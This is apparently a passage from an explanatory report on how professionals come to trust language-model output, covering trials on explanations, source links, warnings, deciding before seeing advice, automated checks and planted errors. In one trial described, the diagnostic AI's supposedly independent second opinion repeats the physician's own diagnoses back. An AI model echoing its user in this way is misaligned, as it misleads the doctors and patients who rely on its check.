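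Time saved can't always be measured, because some people use AI for tasks they couldn't do without it. In an analysis of ChatGPT use at work that Ma and colleagues cite, 16.8% of use involved people doing work outside their own occupation. A product manager who builds a working prototype with an agent, for example, may not have been able to do so before. But they are not a domain expert in that work, in the sense used here, so someone else may have to find the mistakes. The data-science exercise showed that even experts may understand less of what they deliver when they delegate more of it.

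Savings on single tasks are also a poor measure of savings over a whole week. METR (2026), in a note on seven staff members' coding sessions, points out that transcripts leave out the tasks people do without AI. If AI halves the time for tasks that used to fill a third of the week, it saves a sixth of the week.

### How far to believe users now

Most published trials tested models far weaker than today's, so the 2025 slowdown is poor evidence about what experts gain now. Research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, provides some newer evidence. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research this represents. In the simplest version of the calculation, the increase in a researcher's output is

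U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8. Other assumptions about how well code can replace other work barely change the result. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing M by 1.8 lowers U to about 2.1. Kwa's best estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

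In Anthropic's survey of its staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in their own output. That figure includes work other than coding, which Kwa's calculation leaves out, so the comparison isn't exact. The staff were probably right that AI helps a lot but may well have overestimated how much.

A later assessment by METR also suggests a real gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

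The output of stronger models still needs checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. People who use these models for similar work will still have to review and fix the output, and may still underestimate how long that takes.

The error in the 2025 trial offers a rough way to adjust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them. The developers believed that AI had cut their task time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, a difference of 39 percentage points. Someone who claims to work three times as fast believes that a 100-minute task now takes 33 minutes. If people are still wrong by as much as the developers were, the task really takes 72 minutes, which is still a clear saving. Someone who claims to save 20% could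 be losing time. Nobody knows whether the error is still this large, and it probably differs between people and tasks. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey.

A large reported gain is decent evidence of some benefit, especially from an expert who uses a current model, finds out quickly whether the output works and has to fix any mistakes personally. A small reported gain is weak evidence of any benefit. If other people check the output, a manager needs to ask them too. If errors can stay hidden for years, as in hazard analysis, even an accurate report of time saved doesn't show whether the work contains such errors, which matters most.

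## What brings trust into line with reliability?

Efforts to help people use language models better have two aims. Some researchers and companies want people to trust the models more, because a doctor who ignores a good suggestion gets nothing from it. Others want people to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, however much they trust it overall.

The case for more trust starts from results like those of Goh and colleagues, whose physicians did hardly better with GPT-4 than without it, although the model alone far outscored them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls these results sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) worry that people will lose trust in an AI that keeps pointing out its own likely errors and eventually abandon it, and they look for ways to build trust instead. Companies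 also have a commercial reason to want more trust. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, that dropping disclaimers may be one way to win it while competing for users. These efforts count as successful when trust scores or use go up.

Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who reject this aim and want appropriate reliance instead. In signal detection terms, these researchers want a higher d′, meaning that people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A measure can achieve this even if it lowers trust, and raising trust does not guarantee it. But Zhou and colleagues note that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system completely.

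The same trial can look different by these two standards. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose fictional patients with a customised version of GPT-4. Afterwards 99% were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, up from 91%, and about 96% said its recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. The trial was a near-total success at raising trust. But among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, scores on the most important decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, and those whose scores fell probably felt more confident too.

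### Explanations and source links

An explanation can show a reader where an answer goes wrong, or it can just make the answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 US adults, who were not experts. They answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources, which were real and mostly accurate. The last column of this table applies the earlier formula for d′ to the group's totals:

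| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links helped them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

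The links had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. People who open links may also be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Opening links also roughly doubled the time spent on a question.

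Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation.

These results also give a good reason to raise trust. With an AI that is wrong half the time, people answered slightly more questions correctly when they saw links alone than when they saw links with an explanation. If they had accepted right and wrong answers at those same rates from an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would have answered 77% of questions correctly with links and an explanation, and 71% with links alone. Copying every answer would have given them 95%. A lay person therefore gains more from being persuaded as the model improves,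 at least if all errors do equal harm. But the explanation would also lead them to accept more of the few wrong answers.

Citations can mislead people who don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

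Step-by-step explanations can make a language model's output more useful to experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 cases each to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

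Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists mainly by getting them to accept more correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped them notice the model's mistakes, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. The model was also right slightly more often when it had to reason step by step (80% against 75%), although showing the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this.

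The list did the most harm when it was wrong. When its first option was incorrect, radiologists still followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list feel complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. An engineer who reviews an AI's list of hazards may also stop thinking of hazards that aren't on it.

A persuasive explanation can still lead an expert to accept a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest scans with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. The odds that readers would accept a wrong suggestion rose 71% with higher-quality explanations and fell 46% with greater expertise. In one case, the AI named the wrong tumour and gave an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

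### Marking doubtful answers or hiding them

A display that marks doubtful answers could direct an expert's effort to the answers that need it. The best evidence from professionals is the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, where warning signals raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points. The signals showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and marked each recommendation with a number and a red, amber or green light, both based on the average rating from three other kinds of language model.

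The true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't show which part of the signal produced it. The researchers also planted the errors. Other models may find a planted error easier to spot than a mistake that language models commonly make, because they might make the same mistake themselves. If they did, the signal could show a green light for a wrong answer, which would be worse than showing no light.

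Do and Geyer compared marking doubtful content with hiding it. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. The employees were asked to judge whether particular statements were true, and could check a Wikipedia page.

| How the biography treated doubtful facts | Correct judgements | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 3.2 |
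| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.2 |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.3 |
| Wrong facts cut, leaving a visible gap | 86% | 3.9 |
| Wrong facts replaced by vague wording | 90% | 3.9 |

The only statistically reliable differences in judgement are those between the orange highlights and the two versions that hid errors. It is still odd that highlighting the errors didn't help. People with orange highlights opened the Wikipedia page in 37% of tasks, compared with 58% for people without marks. This difference could be chance, but they may have treated the highlights as a substitute for checking the page.

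Hiding errors achieved both aims because it made the text more accurate. Do and Geyer could hide the errors because people had already labelled every fact as right or wrong. Software that estimates which facts are wrong will also cut some true ones and leave some false ones. Readers may be less suspicious of those false facts if the text seems to have been corrected.

For an expert, hiding a fact can also replace an error with an omission. If a draft discharge letter gives the wrong dose, a vaguer version might say the patient takes "a small amount" of the drug. That isn't false, but the patient's next doctor can't use it. Leaving the dose visibly blank is safer because somebody has to fill it in.

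### Warnings

The easiest measure to add is a warning that the AI can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three patients, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had not chosen. They switched in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it.

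The students already gave the advice only about half the weight that people give advice in similar experiments, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. Both diagnoses also fitted each patient, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped students tell bad advice from good.

Zhou and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier that more detailed warnings do lower trust. The participants, US adults and again not professionals, saw either the usual one-line disclaimer or a set of cards with examples of specific risks. Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Also explaining how language models produce such errors made no clear difference.

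Participants didn't become more confident overall in deciding when to use AI. Confidence rose among those who knew more about AI and fell among those who dislike analytical thinking. The cards also made participants less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship, so they applied the warnings to some uses more than others. The experiment didn't test whether they would reject a wrong answer.

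Noticing a problem may not be enough either. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and start work without first understanding the task, and they sometimes accepted false claims after hesitating over them. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) concludes from the review that a warning label doesn't mean anyone will check the answer.

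### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging work so that people have to think for themselves, for example by having them write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports, from earlier research, that this reduces over-reliance. Biswas and Lin add that it takes effort.

Everett and colleagues ran a trial in which one group of practising physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers, and another group gave their answers first. In both groups, the AI then produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with arguments for and against each. The groups' overall scores of 85% and 82% did not differ significantly. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

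This doesn't refute the earlier research. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians did with ordinary resources, so they usually gained by relying on it. Thinking first protects people against wrong advice, but it may also make them stick to a wrong first answer when the advice is right. A doctor who is usually less accurate than the AI may therefore do worse by settling on an answer first. Starting independently is more useful when the main danger is that the AI's list omits something, as in hazard analysis.

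The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly separate analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI had apparently picked up the physician's ideas, so a physician who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly relying on their own diagnoses repeated back to them. This should be easy to avoid if the AI finishes its analysis without access to the physician's, and the physician sees it only after answering.

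Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, whose physicians had the ordinary GPT-4 and gained almost nothing. Because the AI alone scored about 90% in both trials, Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the way their system organised the work. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, since the two trials involved different physicians at different times. But it suggests that physicians can benefit more from an equally good model if the system shows them exactly where they disagree with the model.

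### Training

There is little evidence that teaching people how language models fail helps them judge when to trust the output. The physicians in Pakistan described earlier had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but they still did worse when some recommendations contained errors. Training therefore doesn't make people immune to such errors. The trial couldn't show whether training helps, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

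*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a related trial with 60 physicians, but all of them had taken the training too, so it can show what AI does for trained physicians but not what the training added. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says AI may help doctors more when they also get training or a workflow designed for collaboration. A trial that randomly gave the course to half its doctors, then showed all of them both good and bad advice, would settle much of this.

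Training can only correct over-reliance that comes from a lack of knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people may also over-rely on a system to avoid responsibility for a decision. Someone who wants to be able to blame the software will still over-rely on it after learning about hallucinations.

### Making the check cheaper

All these measures try to change how people judge an answer. Another approach is to make answers so easy to check that judgement hardly matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to corroborate. In the maze experiments described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers were easier to check.

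The most familiar example is the automated test, which programmers use to run a piece of code on a known input and compare the result with the correct one. Once someone has written the tests, checking a new version takes seconds, no matter who or what wrote the code. But the tests cover only what someone thought to test. The flawed models in the data-science exercise, for example, ran without errors. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

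A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules, so mathematicians who use it don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. They do have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Engineers can use the same approach for some software, for example to prove that a signalling program never sends two trains onto the same piece of track. Such a proof applies to the real railway only if the engineers have described the track and the trains accurately.

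Ordinary prose has no such checker, but software can split it into separate claims for a reader to check. The biographies in Do and Geyer's experiment averaged 154 words and contained 34 separate facts. If each fact came with the passage that supports it and took 20 seconds to confirm, checking a whole biography would take about 11 minutes. That is a long time for half a page, but a doctor reading a letter could check only the doses and allergies. Checking claims separately can also miss a misleading summary, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

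How much a cheap check can do depends on the task:

| Output | What a quick check can confirm | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | It passes the existing tests | Cases that nobody wrote a test for |
| Formal proof | Every step follows | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Court filing | The cited rulings exist | Whether they support the argument |
| Discharge letter | Drugs and allergies match the patient's record | Whether the record is right and the plan suits the patient |
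| List of hazards | Each item makes sense | Which hazards are missing |

A quick check can sometimes catch an omission, as with the discharge letter. Software can compare the letter with the allergy list in the patient's record and find any allergy the letter leaves out. This works only because a complete list already exists, whereas no one has a complete list of hazards for a new machine.

Easy checks work best where software can verify the answer, as in programming, accounting and some engineering calculations. They help least with diagnosis, legal strategy and safety analysis, where experts may not learn the right answer for months, if ever. There seem to be no trials that measure whether automated tests or proof checkers improve professionals' reliance on language models. The case for them rests on experiments with simpler tasks and on how hard it is to ignore a failed test.

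### When errors become rare

Better models make the expert's part harder in one respect, because they give the expert less practice in recognising errors. Someone who reads 20 drafts a day sees four errors a day if the model gets one draft in five wrong, but only one every two weeks if it gets one in 200 wrong. Each check is also less likely to find anything. In the earlier cost model, a check past a certain reliability is no longer worth the time it takes.

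Suppose a hospital's old system makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 letters, and the doctors catch 90 of those letters. A new system makes errors in only ten, but the doctors have stopped checking. Ten wrong letters go out in both cases, so the new system saves the doctors a lot of time but makes patients no safer.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that when a task demands more attention than people have, they may rely on a model's output whether or not they are inclined to trust it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people under mental strain are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice.

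Direct evidence about how experts handle rare errors is scarce. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closest because its radiologists saw a run of correct suggestions before the errors began. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so the errors were not rare. Experts may well do worse when only one suggestion in 200 is wrong, but we can't estimate how much worse from this study.

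A second AI that looks for errors can help, though rare errors are a problem for it too. Suppose ten letters in 1,000 contain an error, and the checker flags nine of them but also flags 5% of the correct letters. It will flag about 59 letters, nine of which contain errors. A doctor who reads 59 letters closely is much more likely to stay alert than one who reads 1,000. But about 85% of the flags are false alarms, and people who get repeated false alarms tend to start ignoring the alarms, as Parasuraman and Riley observed of older machines.

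Another option is to plant errors. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which gives screeners practice and shows how many they catch. A hospital could put a known error into one draft letter in 50 and alert the doctor if they approve it. If doctors catch 80 of 100 planted errors and the system gets one letter in 200 wrong, about one letter in 1,000 goes out with an error.

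That estimate assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but they may well be easier to spot. The hospital would also need to be sure that no planted error reached a patient. The method also keeps doctors alert by making the system seem less reliable than it is, so in a sense it works by making them trust the system too little.

Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how well people catch them. Besides the trials described earlier, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions a randomised trial that tested how susceptible 111 medical students were to plausible errors. No one appears to have tested whether regularly planting errors keeps professionals alert while they use a language model at work.

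In an audit, a second expert checks a random sample of finished letters against the patients' notes, without seeing the AI's draft. This shows how many errors, including omissions, remain after the doctors' checks, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert during a working day. Audits are slow when errors are rare. To be 95% sure that fewer than one letter in 200 is wrong, the auditor would have to check about 600 letters and find no errors. A new version of the model could arrive before the auditor has finished.
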